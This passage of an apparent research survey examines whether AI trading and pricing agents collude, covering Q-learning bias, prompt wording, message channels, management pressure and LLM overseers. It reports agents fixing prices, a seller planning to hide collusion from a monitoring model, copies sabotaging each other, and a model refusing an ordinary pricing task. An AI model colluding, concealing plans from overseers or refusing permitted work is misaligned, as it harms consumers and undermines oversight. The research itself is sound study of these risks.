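The bias arises because bad luck distorts a speculator's estimates for longer than good luck does. If noise traders happen to buy when the speculator buys, they push up the price it pays, and it may make a large loss. It then lowers its estimate for that order size and stops choosing it, so the estimate stays too low. If noise traders happen to sell, the speculator makes a large profit and its estimate becomes too high. But it keeps choosing that order size, so ordinary results soon correct the estimate.

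Larger orders are more exposed to this. Suppose one of our two traders has a rival that buys 4 units, and noise traders buy or sell 12 units with equal probability. An order of 4 earns 16 on average and an order of 3 earns 15, so the trader should buy 4. Suppose it starts with these correct estimates, uses a learning rate of 0.1 and ignores future rounds. If the noise traders buy, the order of 4 loses 32, and its estimate drops to 0.9 × 16 − 0.1 × 32 = 11.2. The trader switches to 3. Even if the noise traders buy again, the order of 3 loses only 21 and its estimate drops to 11.4, which is still above 11.2, so the trader doesn't switch back.

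If the other trader has the same experience, both buy 3 and earn 18 on average. Their estimates for the smaller order rise, and the larger order looks even worse by comparison. An order of 4 would now earn 20 against a rival that buys 3, but neither trader tries it often enough to learn this. Dou told Fortune that the machines "just believed sub-optimal trading behavior as optimal" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*).

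More noise reduces collusion under price triggers but increases it under the learning bias. Patience increases collusion under price triggers but has little effect under the learning bias, because the agents are not weighing a gain now against a punishment later. Adding speculators reduces collusion in both cases. Dou and colleagues find these patterns in both their theory and their simulations.

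The short list of order sizes is a bigger problem for this second mechanism. If noise kept the agents from learning anything and they settled on arbitrary orders, they would still score about 0.68 by the calculation above, so a high index alone cannot distinguish biased traders from traders that learned nothing. The average order should be near the middle of the list for traders that learned nothing and lower for biased traders.

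Independent work on a different problem supports the idea that Q-learning agents become too cautious after bad outcomes. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a mutual fund. The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund's strong finances gave them no reason to. The paper attributes this to the "hot stove effect", in which someone who has been burned once avoids the stove and never learns that it is usually cold.

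### Is a shared bias collusion?

Two traders stuck at 3 units are colluding under the definition that Dou and colleagues use, which requires that agents earn more than they would by competing and that each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Harrington's definition excludes them because neither punishes the other. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may not count as collusion in the terminology of Calvano and colleagues either.

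Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the word "collusion" for both mechanisms. He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, whereas the algorithms act without agreement, communication or intent, according to the Wharton paper's own abstract. The objection fits ordinary and legal usage, but most economists would still call the price-trigger strategy tacit collusion because each trader's restraint depends on how the others would react. The objection is more persuasive for the learning bias, because an agent with that bias would trade just as cautiously if its rivals ignored it.

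The mutual fund experiment supports Brown on this second point. A similar bias made investors abandon a healthy fund, which was not collusion. Whether excessive caution raises or lowers profits depends on the market.

How long the profits last also depends on the mechanism. If a trader without the bias replaces one of our two cautious traders, it can buy 4.5 units at its rival's expense, and the rival has no strategy for responding. Price-trigger traders would respond by trading aggressively themselves. A regulator might therefore only need to let in better-designed competitors to end restraint caused by bias, but this would do less against price-trigger strategies. Dou and colleagues nonetheless argue that both mechanisms deserve equal attention because they affect the market in much the same way.

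### Speculators that plan ahead

The agents described so far react to what has happened. In a follow-up study, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave speculators a planning module, which lets an agent anticipate how its trades today will affect its later opportunities. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), published on 13 October, brought the research to a wider audience. The underlying paper has almost the same title, and an abstract appears in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), which announced a talk Dou gave in March.

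This market includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who would normally bet against a mispriced asset but can trade only limited amounts. When good news arrives, the speculators buy together and push the price above what the news justifies. The positive-feedback investors buy too, which pushes it higher. The speculators then sell to them gradually, and the price returns to the asset's true value. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

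Coordinating on such a bubble is harder than holding back on orders. Suppose good news makes an asset worth 105, and two speculators plan to push it to 115 before selling slowly. At 115, each would do better by selling everything before the other does. The abstract calls this time inconsistency, because the speculators no longer want to follow their original plan once the bubble has formed.

A speculator can also cheat earlier, by not buying its share. The bubble may then never grow large, so the other speculator has little to take away as punishment. When trend-following was strong, the simulated speculators overcame both problems with what the abstract calls compounded price-trigger rules, again without communicating. Goldstein says the mechanism resembles the simpler price triggers, but that sustaining this behaviour requires more.

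The simple reactive version of Q-learning did not produce the same price path. Goldstein thinks the planning result should worry regulators more than the earlier one, because it involves volatile and fragile prices as well as lost competition. The strategy resembles a pump-and-dump scheme, except that these speculators start from genuine news and exaggerate it. This would make it hard to detect, because the first purchases look like ordinary trading on good information.

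The result depends on there being enough investors who chase trends and too few arbitrageurs able to stop them. Real markets contain both groups, but the simulation does not show how often they occur in the right proportions, or whether trend-followers would keep chasing trends while losing money.

### The dispute over Q-learning

Critics of this research doubt that we can learn much about real trading systems from a table of estimates updated one cell at a time over millions of rounds. They object to the algorithm's settings, the length of training and the way the agents update their estimates.

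Some settings clearly matter, including the learning rate. In textbook Q-learning, this rate shrinks over time so that luck averages out. Dou and colleagues keep it at 0.01, so the latest 100 experiences with an order always determine about 63 per cent of the agent's estimate of that order's value. The agents therefore remain sensitive to recent luck, and the learning bias also depends on this sensitivity.

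Dou and colleagues reply that practitioners often keep such settings constant too. They report that collusion persists across a broad range of learning rates and exploration rates, when the speculators use different learning rates, and when a second layer of Q-learning chooses the rate. The starting estimates made little difference, and replacing the market maker with a Q-learning agent did not change the results. Giving the speculators a longer memory strengthened collusion through price triggers. These checks counter the objection that the result depends on one lucky combination of settings, but they all use Q-learning.

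The training time is harder to defend. If a market traded one new asset every second around the clock, 20 million periods would take about 230 days, and 50 billion would take nearly 1,600 years. No firm could afford the losses from an agent trading badly for that long. Dou and colleagues answer that hedge funds often train their agents in simulated markets before using them in live ones, much as developers of self-driving cars use virtual roads.

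This reply solves the problem of time, but in the experiments the speculators learn together and each adapts to the rival it will face, whereas two hedge funds would train their agents separately. An agent that learned separately to hold back after a moderate price move might meet a rival with a different threshold, or with none. The learning bias could survive separate training more easily, because an agent can acquire it from noise alone.

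The objection about updating involves the word "synchronous", which has two meanings. In one sense, learning is synchronous when an agent updates every cell of its table after each round, including those for orders it did not place. A trader that bought 3 units could work out what 4 would have earned and correct its estimate without risking the larger order. This would remove the main source of the learning bias, since the estimates for all orders would keep being updated.

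The agents in Dou and colleagues' study learn asynchronously, updating only their estimate for the order they placed. Dou and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that synchronous learning, which also updates the estimates for other orders, requires exact knowledge of how the market works and goes wrong if that knowledge is mistaken. But a trading firm does not need exact knowledge to improve on an estimate that is no longer being updated. If it knew roughly how much its own orders move the price, it could tell that a loss came mostly from bad luck.

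In its other sense, "synchronous" refers to when the agents act. All the speculators in this market submit their orders at the same moment. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, discussed earlier, suggests that simultaneous moves may exaggerate accidental restraint and understate reward and punishment, although that study concerned sellers rather than securities traders.

Goldstein argues that the simulation results are credible for real markets because algorithms do not behave differently in a laboratory, as people may. A Q-learning agent does follow the same procedure anywhere, but the argument is weaker about the market, because what the agent learns depends on the noise, the other investors and the rivals, all of which the researchers chose.

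Evidence from other algorithms is mixed. Frick's sellers, which used a different learning method, also reached high prices but learned effective punishments in only a minority of his simulations. In the mutual fund experiment, Anand and colleagues also tested investors run by large language models, which never withdrew when the fund was strong and so did not share the Q-learning investors' bias. When the fund's condition was middling, they struggled to coordinate and their decisions were hard to predict.

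## What "without human instruction" means

A Q-learning agent receives only a numerical reward for profit, so nobody can influence it through the wording of an instruction. An LLM agent reads a prompt, and whoever wrote it may have encouraged collusion without mentioning it. When researchers report that agents colluded "without instruction", they may mean that nobody ordered the agents to collude, that nothing in the prompt hinted at collusion, that the tools supplied did not encourage it, or that the designers could not have foreseen it.

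Readers can usually check whether anyone ordered collusion, because most researchers publish or describe their prompts. None of the pricing and trading prompts quoted so far contains such an order, although Anthropic has not published the prompt for its pricing game. Hints are much harder to rule out, because even a reminder to protect profits can change what agents do.

### Sellers that cannot send messages

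In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, latest version August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave their sellers no tool for messaging each other. In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds in the market model used by Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the price that maximizes joint profit is about 1.92. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds, along with the plans it had written in the previous round. The prompt included no description of demand and no indication that the rival was also a program.

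Fish and colleagues gave every agent the same opening text, which made long-run profit its top priority. They then added one of two endings, each instructing it to explore many pricing strategies. In the profit wording, they also warned it not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the undercutting wording, they suggested risky or aggressive options and noted that a seller with a lower price than its competitor usually sells more.

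The researchers ran the market 21 times with each wording. Under the undercutting wording, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, nearly halfway from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. Under the profit wording, prices were substantially higher and in some runs exceeded the joint-profit price. The undercutting wording gave the agents no new information, since agents with either wording answered yes in all 20 trials when the researchers asked whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more.

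Wording had a similar effect in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Two bidders who both value an item at $10 should compete until they bid about $10. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below that, and each earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average. Agents earned only 0.6 per cent when reminded that higher bids win more often.

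### Fear of a price war

To find out why the wording mattered, Fish and colleagues searched the pricing agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. About 60 per cent of the 221 came from agents with the profit wording. The researchers then rewound the games to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent choose its price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The plans therefore influence the agents' prices, but each change is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and joint-profit prices.

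The sellers also reacted weakly to each other's prices. Under the profit wording, when one seller charged 10 cents less than usual, the other charged about 1 cent less in the next round, and the reaction then faded. When both charge 1.80, each earns about 33 per round. A seller that charges 1.70 for one round earns an extra 2.8, and an average reaction from its rival would cost it only about 1.1 over all later rounds. The rival might react more strongly to an obvious undercut than to an ordinary price change. If it doesn't, these sellers kept prices high without an effective punishment, and they were not colluding by Harrington's definition.

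In another test, the researchers changed the undercutting wording to tell both sellers that early profits were always preferable to later ones. In theory this should have made collusion harder, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play down its importance, made the model consider it more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also sets patience through the prompt, by giving agents different time horizons, and argues that collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. The two results are compatible because Fish and colleagues made both sellers equally impatient.

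### Newer models and other wordings

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the profit wording. Prices averaged 1.79 and each seller earned 27.2 per round, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 at the joint-profit price. By this measure they colluded less successfully than the GPT-4 sellers, which had earned 28.6 even with the undercutting wording.

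*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared both wordings using DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit wording again produced higher prices, with 76 per cent of runs ending above the competitive price, compared with 29 per cent for the undercutting wording. The average price with the undercutting wording was below the competitive level. For this model, whether the sellers appeared to collude depended on the last few lines of the instruction.

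Jain and Kiran's two-product experiment, in which Gemini agents chose how much to produce, suggests the same. One prompt told each agent to outperform its rival and use aggressive tactics, and the other asked for efficient production. Agents given the efficiency prompt had each specialised in a different product by the second round, while those given the competitive prompt had only partly divided the market by the fifth. Jain and Kiran describe only one ten-round game for each prompt, so the difference could be due to chance.

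A firm could write any of these prompts without thinking about collusion, but it is hard to say which of them contains a hint. A warning against harming profits may discourage price cuts, and a reminder that low prices sell more may encourage them. The main experiment by Fish and colleagues has no version with the opening text alone, so it does not show which ending changed the agents' behaviour more.

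### Sellers with a message channel

Agrawal and colleagues let sellers message one another in ten sessions but not in ten others. In their metal market, five sellers valued each lot at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100. Each agent ran on GPT-4.1 and could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The researchers set the opening orders themselves, with random asks from $95 to $100 and random bids from $80 to $85, because the agents' own first orders varied widely and influenced the rest of the session.

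The mean trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap (88.06 to 92.87 with messages, 86.18 to 89.69 without), and their widths suggest that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6 per cent of the time. Sessions with messages also showed other signs of coordination. The sellers' asks became more alike as the session went on, and the model that read their private reasoning gave them higher coordination scores.

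But the sellers who could talk made less total profit, $450.60 compared with $612.82 for those who could not, although the intervals for these figures also overlap. Dividing the profits by the average margins suggests that they sold only about 43 of a possible 150 lots per session, compared with about 80 without messages. They held out for prices that the buyers often refused.

If every seller had traded in every round at the $90 benchmark, the sellers would have earned $1,500. Both groups earned less than half of that, so although the sellers with messages tried to collude, they did not profit from it. But $90 is only a convention, as explained earlier, and the same 150 trades would have earned $750 at $85.

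The market also gives sellers little reason to undercut. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran a small pilot of a similar auction with GPT-6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model. All five sellers asked the same price in every round, and the price then held for ten rounds. This happened even when Cahyono erased the sellers' memories, because they read the public trade record and matched it. Cahyono points out that no seller gains by undercutting when each buyer and seller trades only one lot. A steady price above $90 therefore does not require an agreement. Cahyono also piloted Fish and colleagues' pricing game with the same model. Newly started agents did not price competitively there either, so the pilot could not show whether collusion persisted.

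Agrawal and colleagues did not suggest in the prompt that sellers use the channel to collude, but they expected capable models to see its presence as "an implicit nudge towards collusive behavior". The channel lets sellers coordinate and may also give them the impression that someone expects them to. An experimenter could separate these effects by telling sellers about a channel that does not work. If prices still rose, the impression alone would be enough to raise them.

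The prompt may have contained other hints at collusion. It included requests for each seller to balance high margins against completing trades, and to plan its price using "prior research of game theory, logic, and market economics". That research includes a great deal about cartels.

### Pressure from management

In further sessions, Agrawal and colleagues added a message from the seller's chief executive, saying that management was tracking the average price of the seller's completed trades and would have it "decommissioned" if its margins were not healthy. In other sessions, they told sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of any seller that colluded. The last column below shows sales estimated from the reported profits and prices.

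| Condition | Mean trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $612.82 | 80 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $450.60 | 43 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $377.81 | 23 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $364.69 | 58 |
| Messages, pressure and oversight | $96.16 | $449.89 | 28 |

Pressure had a much larger effect on the price than messages did. In round 10 of one session, a seller urged the others to stay above $96.57 because unity was their "strongest tool", although nobody had sold anything yet.

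The chief executive's message comes close to an instruction to raise prices. A seller judged on its average price does better with one sale at $96 than with 30 sales at $90, whatever the other sellers do. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that sellers under pressure may simply have been reluctant to lower their prices, without colluding.

Oversight brought the price down to about what it was without messages. This may be partly because the experimenters limited all later messages to five characters once the overseer, another language model, found strong evidence of collusion. Oversight made almost no difference when the sellers were also under pressure from the chief executive.

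A different kind of pressure did not lead to collusion. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) had Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, act as a silver trader at Deutsche Bank. The simulation used chats from a real lawsuit over silver price-fixing, and in each session a trader at the rival bank UBS asked the agent six times to help move the price. In some sessions, memos from management reported a $4 million loss and warned that another would close the desk. In others, they reported a profit and promised expansion. The memos raised trading volume 10 to 19 times but did not make the agent more likely to trade as UBS asked. The results may differ because the chief executive in the metal auction wanted high prices, which sellers could support by colluding, whereas the silver desk needed profit, which the agent could seek by trading more.

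The wording of UBS's request mattered more. The agent traded in the requested direction 5 per cent of the time after a neutral request. This rose to 25 per cent when UBS added that both banks would otherwise lose money, and to 33 per cent when it also made the agent responsible for preventing the loss. The study is still in progress, and Margolin cautions that such a trade does not prove an intention to collude. Nobody at the agent's own bank ordered it to collude, but its rival asked it to, so the experiment tests whether an agent will accept an invitation rather than whether it will think of colluding by itself.

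### "Solely" an execution algorithm

The prompt for the sealed-bid auction in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* defined the agent's role unusually narrowly, as "solely" an execution algorithm. In finance, that term usually means a program that carries out trades someone else has decided on. A separate control system handled portfolio strategy, capital allocation and risk checks, which the prompt placed "outside the scope of your operational mandate".

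A sceptic could argue that this wording explains the collusion. An agent told that another system handles risk may assume that system would block anything illegal, so anything it can do must be allowed. Comparing the message tool to WhatsApp also suggests informal chat outside official systems. In 2021, US regulators fined JPMorgan $200 million for failing to keep records of business messages staff sent through WhatsApp and other personal channels.

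The models may also have recognised that they were playing a game. According to the post itself, the benchmark behind the experiment "is fundamentally a game" and its midpoint prices are unrealistic. Economics textbooks contain many similar exercises, in which students must find the outcome that is best for all the sellers together. A model that recognises such an exercise may propose a price floor much as a board game player proposes an alliance. The post reports no test for this.

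One reply to the sceptic is that the narrow mandate could equally discourage collusion. An execution algorithm has no reason to negotiate prices with rivals, so an agent that took the mandate literally would stay silent. Risk checks also usually cover possible losses and position sizes, and a model need not assume they cover price-fixing.

A stronger reply is that agents collude without this wording. The vending machine agents described earlier ran whole businesses, and the sellers in Fish and colleagues' study raised prices without a narrow mandate or a message tool. The wording may still have made collusion more common in the auction. Measuring that effect would require running the same auction without the description of the agent's mandate, and the post reports no such comparison.

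The suggestion that the models were only playing a game is harder to answer. Some models respond as if such a task had consequences. Claude 2.1, which Fish and colleagues tried before choosing GPT-4, refused to continue in two of its three test runs, writing in one that detailed pricing advice could "take advantage of consumers". A seller in the metal auction, aware of the overseer, planned to appear open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing". A model that thought nothing was at stake would have less reason to refuse or to hide its plans, but it might still do either to fit the role.

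The post also argues that a real trading system would give a model the same kind of simplified text description of its market. If models cannot reliably tell a real market from a game, they may use the same strategies in both. The July vending competition does not show whether they would, because its models knew they were in a simulation and the competition included no real market for comparison.

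### Which claims the evidence supports

| Experiment | Did anyone ask for collusion? | Did the prompt hint at it? | Did the tools invite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning agents (Calvano and colleagues; Dou and colleagues) | No | There was no prompt | There was no message tool |
| Pricing without messages (Fish and colleagues) | No | Possibly, since wording changed prices | There was no message tool |
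| Metal auction with messages (Agrawal and colleagues) | No | Possibly | Probably |
| Metal auction with pressure (Agrawal and colleagues) | No | Yes, by rewarding high prices | Probably |
| Sealed-bid auction (*An inquiry into emergent collusion*) | No | Possibly | Probably |
| Vending machines (Andon Labs) | No | No clear sign of it | Less clearly, since email has many uses |
| Card and apple games (Zeng and Rudzicz) | No | Yes, by offering a secret advantage | Yes |
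| Silver trading (Margolin) | Yes, a rival bank | Yes, in the rival's messages | Yes, through a chat with the rival |

None of these experiments shows that collusion was unforeseeable. Many of the researchers were looking for it, and Agrawal and colleagues predicted that the channel would encourage it. Green and Porter published their theory of price triggers in 1984, and Calvano and colleagues published their experiment in 2020, so a firm that lets such agents set its prices today has had plenty of warning.

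A firm cannot easily foresee how its own prompt will affect a particular model, and asking the model does not help. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether using it to help set prices would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers. It answered that it would not, and called such coordination illegal and unethical in many jurisdictions. An earlier version of GPT-4 had already kept prices above the competitive level in their experiment. A merchant who foresaw the risk, asked about it and relied on that answer would have been misled.

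## Is collusion among the first strategies agents try?

Some researchers expect AI agents to collude without being pushed to. Ghaemi writes that LLM agents pursue long-term reward regardless of ethical or legal constraints, which makes collusion "the most natural path to increase efficiency". If Ghaemi is right, agents should try collusion early, without first failing at competition.

The argument needs five premises:

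1. The agent's only goal is profit.
2. The market pays agents more for joint restraint than for rivalry.
3. The agent can see this at once, because it has read about cartels or can work it out.
4. It expects its rivals to reason as it does.
5. Nothing it values, and nothing in its instructions, weighs against colluding.

Agents propose or attempt collusion early. "Early" is ambiguous, because an agent can propose a price floor in its first message and still take many rounds to settle on a high price.

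### Profit now or later

Most of the simulated markets meet the first premise, but collusion requires an agent to care about later profits in particular. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two sellers running on a version of DeepSeek-R1 competed in the pricing market of Calvano and colleagues. They settled at an average price of $1.80 when the prompt gave them a discount factor of 0.95, and at the competitive price of $1.47 when it gave them a discount factor of zero, so that only the current round counted. Fish and colleagues found that playing down the future made almost no difference, but their milder instruction only ranked early profits above later ones.

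Agents in real use usually have more than one goal. Margolin told the silver-trading agent to serve clients and manage risk as well as make a profit, and it rarely went along with neutrally worded requests to move the price. The experiment didn't test an agent with profit as its only goal, so we can't tell how much the other goals mattered.

### Whether restraint pays

Our two traders earn more when both hold back than when both compete, so the second premise is true of them as a pair. But each would earn the most if only the other held back.

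*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) shows this conflict in a market where five LLM firms choose how much to produce. In all three experiments, the four largest firms, which together held 95 per cent of the market, produced less than they would under competition. The smallest produced more and profited from the others' restraint, so a firm in that position has no reason to propose a cartel.

The paper calls the large firms' restraint intentional because the market would have returned almost exactly to the competitive outcome within six steps if every firm had made its best response. This shows that the competitive outcome was easy to reach, but not that the firms knew what it was and chose to avoid it.

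Undercutting can also earn more than keeping prices high when rivals are slow to adapt. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied two sellers of the same good, where the cheaper one wins every customer. One LLM seller revised its pricing every 25 rounds. Against each of four standard learning algorithms, it earned 71 to 72 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mainly by undercutting them. Collusion can also backfire, as it did in Agrawal and colleagues' study, where sellers earned less when they could talk to each other.

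### How quickly agents see the opportunity

An LLM agent can propose a price floor in its first message, whereas a learning agent has to discover by trial and error which moves pay. The difference in speed is enormous:

| Agents | How soon |
|---|---|
| LLM sellers with a private channel (Anthropic) | Offer to coordinate in round 1, price floors by round 3 |
| One LLM seller against a simple pricing rule (Bichler and colleagues) | Equal prices from round 3, the highest allowed price from round 21 |
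| Two LLM sellers without messages (*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*) | Prices close together from about round 95 on average |
| Q-learning sellers (Calvano and colleagues) | Settled after 850,000 rounds on average |
| Q-learning traders (Dou and colleagues) | Settled after at least 20 million rounds |

The second row describes a single run. The rival followed a rule that raised its price one step after every sale and lowered it one step after every round without a sale. From round 3 the LLM seller charged the same price as the rival, so the two split the customers. The rule counted this as a sale and raised the rival's price, and the LLM seller followed it up to the ceiling.

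Two LLM sellers took longer to find a common price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* counted a pair as settled once their prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds. Patient pairs met this test after 195 rounds on average, so their prices came together at about round 95. In the run that the paper describes in detail, both sellers tried different prices for about 75 rounds. One opened at $5.00, which was a bad guess rather than an attempt at collusion, since the price that maximised joint profit was $1.92. Sellers that cared only about the current round came together at about round 59, so this model found the competitive price sooner than the collusive one.

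When the researchers gave the model the demand formula, it calculated both the competitive price and the monopoly price to within 5 per cent, so it had the textbook knowledge. In the repeated market it did not have the formula and had to search for a price. An agent trained on text about cartels can therefore predict that a high common price would be profitable, but may not be able to work out which price to propose.

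What the agent can observe also matters. Bichler and colleagues found that LLM sellers competing with each other kept prices high when they set a price every round and saw a full record of past rounds, including the rival's prices. Sellers that received a summary of past results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds soon cut prices almost to cost. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, prices fell most when they hid the rival's prices or summarised the record. The sellers discussed the rival in 96 to 99 per cent of their written plans when they had full records and could see its prices, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when they had neither. The third premise therefore depends partly on whether the designer shows the agent its rivals' prices.

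Collusion is not among the first strategies that learning agents try. The Q-learning traders studied by Dou and colleagues traded aggressively for a time before they learned restraint. Many other learning agents never collude. Bichler and colleagues paired seven non-LLM algorithms with each other and with copies of themselves for ten million rounds. One algorithm, UCB, favours prices that have done well or that it has seldom tried, and two copies of it kept prices near the ceiling. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended close to the competitive price.

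*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) likewise reports algorithms that reach the competitive price in the kind of market where Q-learners collude. It also proves that some algorithms can reach arbitrarily high prices even though they meet a standard test of good learning. A learning agent may therefore end up colluding, depending on its algorithm, but it does not collude at first.

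### Rivals that reason alike

The fourth premise looks strongest when every agent runs on the same model. Anthropic gives several examples of copies making similar choices from almost unlimited options. Agents in a writing workshop, given no guidance on subject matter, repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a swarm of agents had to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler that can compile itself.

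Traders that choose alike do not necessarily collude. Suppose each of our two traders must buy either 3 or 4 units in a single round. If the other buys 3, a trader earns 20 by buying 4 and 18 by buying 3. If the other buys 4, the trader earns 16 by buying 4 and 15 by buying 3. Buying 4 earns more in both cases, so two copies that reason this way both buy 4 and compete.

A copy could reason differently and treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. If it expects the other to match it with probability *q*, then

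value of buying 3 = 18*q* + 15(1 − *q*)

value of buying 4 = 16*q* + 20(1 − *q*)

Buying 3 is better when *q* is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent). Philosophers disagree about whether buying 3 is then rational, because it does not cause the other trader to buy 3. The fourth premise supports collusion only if agents reason in this second way, or if they expect to meet again and to respond to each other's moves.

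Copies that reason in the first way would behave like the agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, which all defected at the same time. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They would all have gained by submitting fewer requests, but without another way to coordinate, they flooded the system. In one run, it accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

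Copies of a model may also fail to expect that they think alike. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, a newer model, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

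Telling an agent that it is similar to the others does not seem to be enough to make it collude either. Margolin told the silver trader that agents of the same model ran the other banks' desks, but the trader still rarely agreed to neutrally worded requests.

When copies do keep prices high, they may simply share a mistake. Gode and Sunder showed in 1993 that a well-designed market can be efficient even if its traders are naive, but Aldridge points out that their result assumes the traders make independent errors. If every seller runs on a model that overestimates the right price, no seller undercuts the others, even though none has thought about what its rivals will do.

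Colluding agents also do not have to be copies of one another. The vending machine sellers that agreed on a $2.15 floor came from three different developers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a larger and a smaller language model reached a price of $1.78, almost the same as the $1.80 reached by two copies of the larger one. The mixed pair needed more than twice as many rounds, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. A language model paired with a Q-learning agent did not settle within 1,000 rounds, and prices stayed within 8 per cent of the competitive level. Similarity may therefore speed up collusion without being necessary for it.

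Anthropic expects agents in real markets to vary more than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models.

### What weighs against colluding

In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, the judge scored between 19 and 75 per cent of games as clearly collusive, depending on the model. This suggests that the five premises don't all hold for every model, since every model would collude if they did.

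A low rate of collusion can mean that a model objects to colluding or that it never thought of it. The clearest evidence of an objection comes from Claude Opus 5.5, which repeatedly considered and rejected collusion in its vending machine games. It recognised the opportunity, so for this model the third premise held and the fifth failed. GPT-4o's low rate is harder to interpret, because GPT-4o is an older model and may plan less. Developers teach their models different rules about deception and illegal conduct, but none of the experiments varied only that training, so they can't show how much of the difference between models comes from values.

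A model's objection may depend on whether it recognises what it is doing. In Zeng and Rudzicz's study, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down secret tools when they were described as unfair but accepted them when that description was removed. Margolin reports that emphasising losses, gains, blame or credit made the silver trader less likely to recognise manipulation.

Those requests also offer some evidence about timing. Across the four kinds of emphasis, the agent went along with 52 requests, and I calculate from Margolin's percentages that 48 of those were among the first two of the six requests in a session. However, the requests came in the same order in every session, so the later ones may simply have been harder to go along with. The agent was also responding to invitations rather than proposing anything itself.

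Instructions against collusion have some effect. When Garra added a warning to the prompt, the sellers' prices fell but stayed above the competitive level. The GPT-5-mini sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion.

### How people behave

Agents that propose a cartel as soon as they can talk behave much like people in laboratory markets. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared Bertrand markets in which human sellers could or could not communicate, and varied the number of firms. It found that talking raised profits for any number of firms, and most in medium-sized markets. The sellers kept colluding successfully after they could no longer talk.

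In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) had people play firms in groups of two, four and six and choose how much to produce, with and without written chat. Without chat, groups of two found it easier to restrict output than larger groups did. Firms that can already do this have less to gain from a cartel, so cartels may not form in the markets where collusion is easiest. LLM sellers that can match each other's prices on a public listings board may likewise have less reason to propose a price floor, and a researcher who counts only written proposals would miss their collusion.

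*Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) reports another experiment, on which messages help people collude. In its game, people could sustain high prices only if they shared an understanding that cheating would bring punishment. Subjects chose a low, medium or high price in the first period of each round and could respond in later play. Credible threats to punish cheating, made before play began, helped collusion most, and promises to collude also helped. Subjects also colluded more when they could renegotiate, despite the renegotiation problem described earlier.

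In an earlier version of the study, Cooper and Kühn (2009) report that collusion rose at first and then collapsed among subjects restricted to a few set messages, which could not express a plan such as "if you cheat, I will cut my price". Among subjects who could chat freely, it declined at first and later recovered.

People also try to collude early if they can talk to each other, and their first attempts often fail. LLM agents are not unusual in trying, but they may differ in what they say. Tran and Yu let traders running on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, send one message per round. Between 79 and 84 per cent of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and the traders did not respond when one of them deviated. In this they resembled the human subjects whose set messages did not allow them to make a credible threat. Larger models can make threats, as Claude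 Opus 5 did when it warned its vending machine rivals of a price war.

It is hard to say whether agents collude faster than people, because these experiments used different games and payoffs. A fair test would put people and LLM agents into the same market with the same chat window. Struski and colleagues compared people and agents in the same type of market, but without chat. The competitive price was $2.00. In the first round, prices averaged $1.80 in markets of human traders, $2.00 with GPT-5.4 agents, $1.94 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $2.33 with GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore gave no sign of opening with high prices, although low bids from buyers could have hidden an attempt by sellers to raise them.

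### Competition, failed attempts and slow collusion

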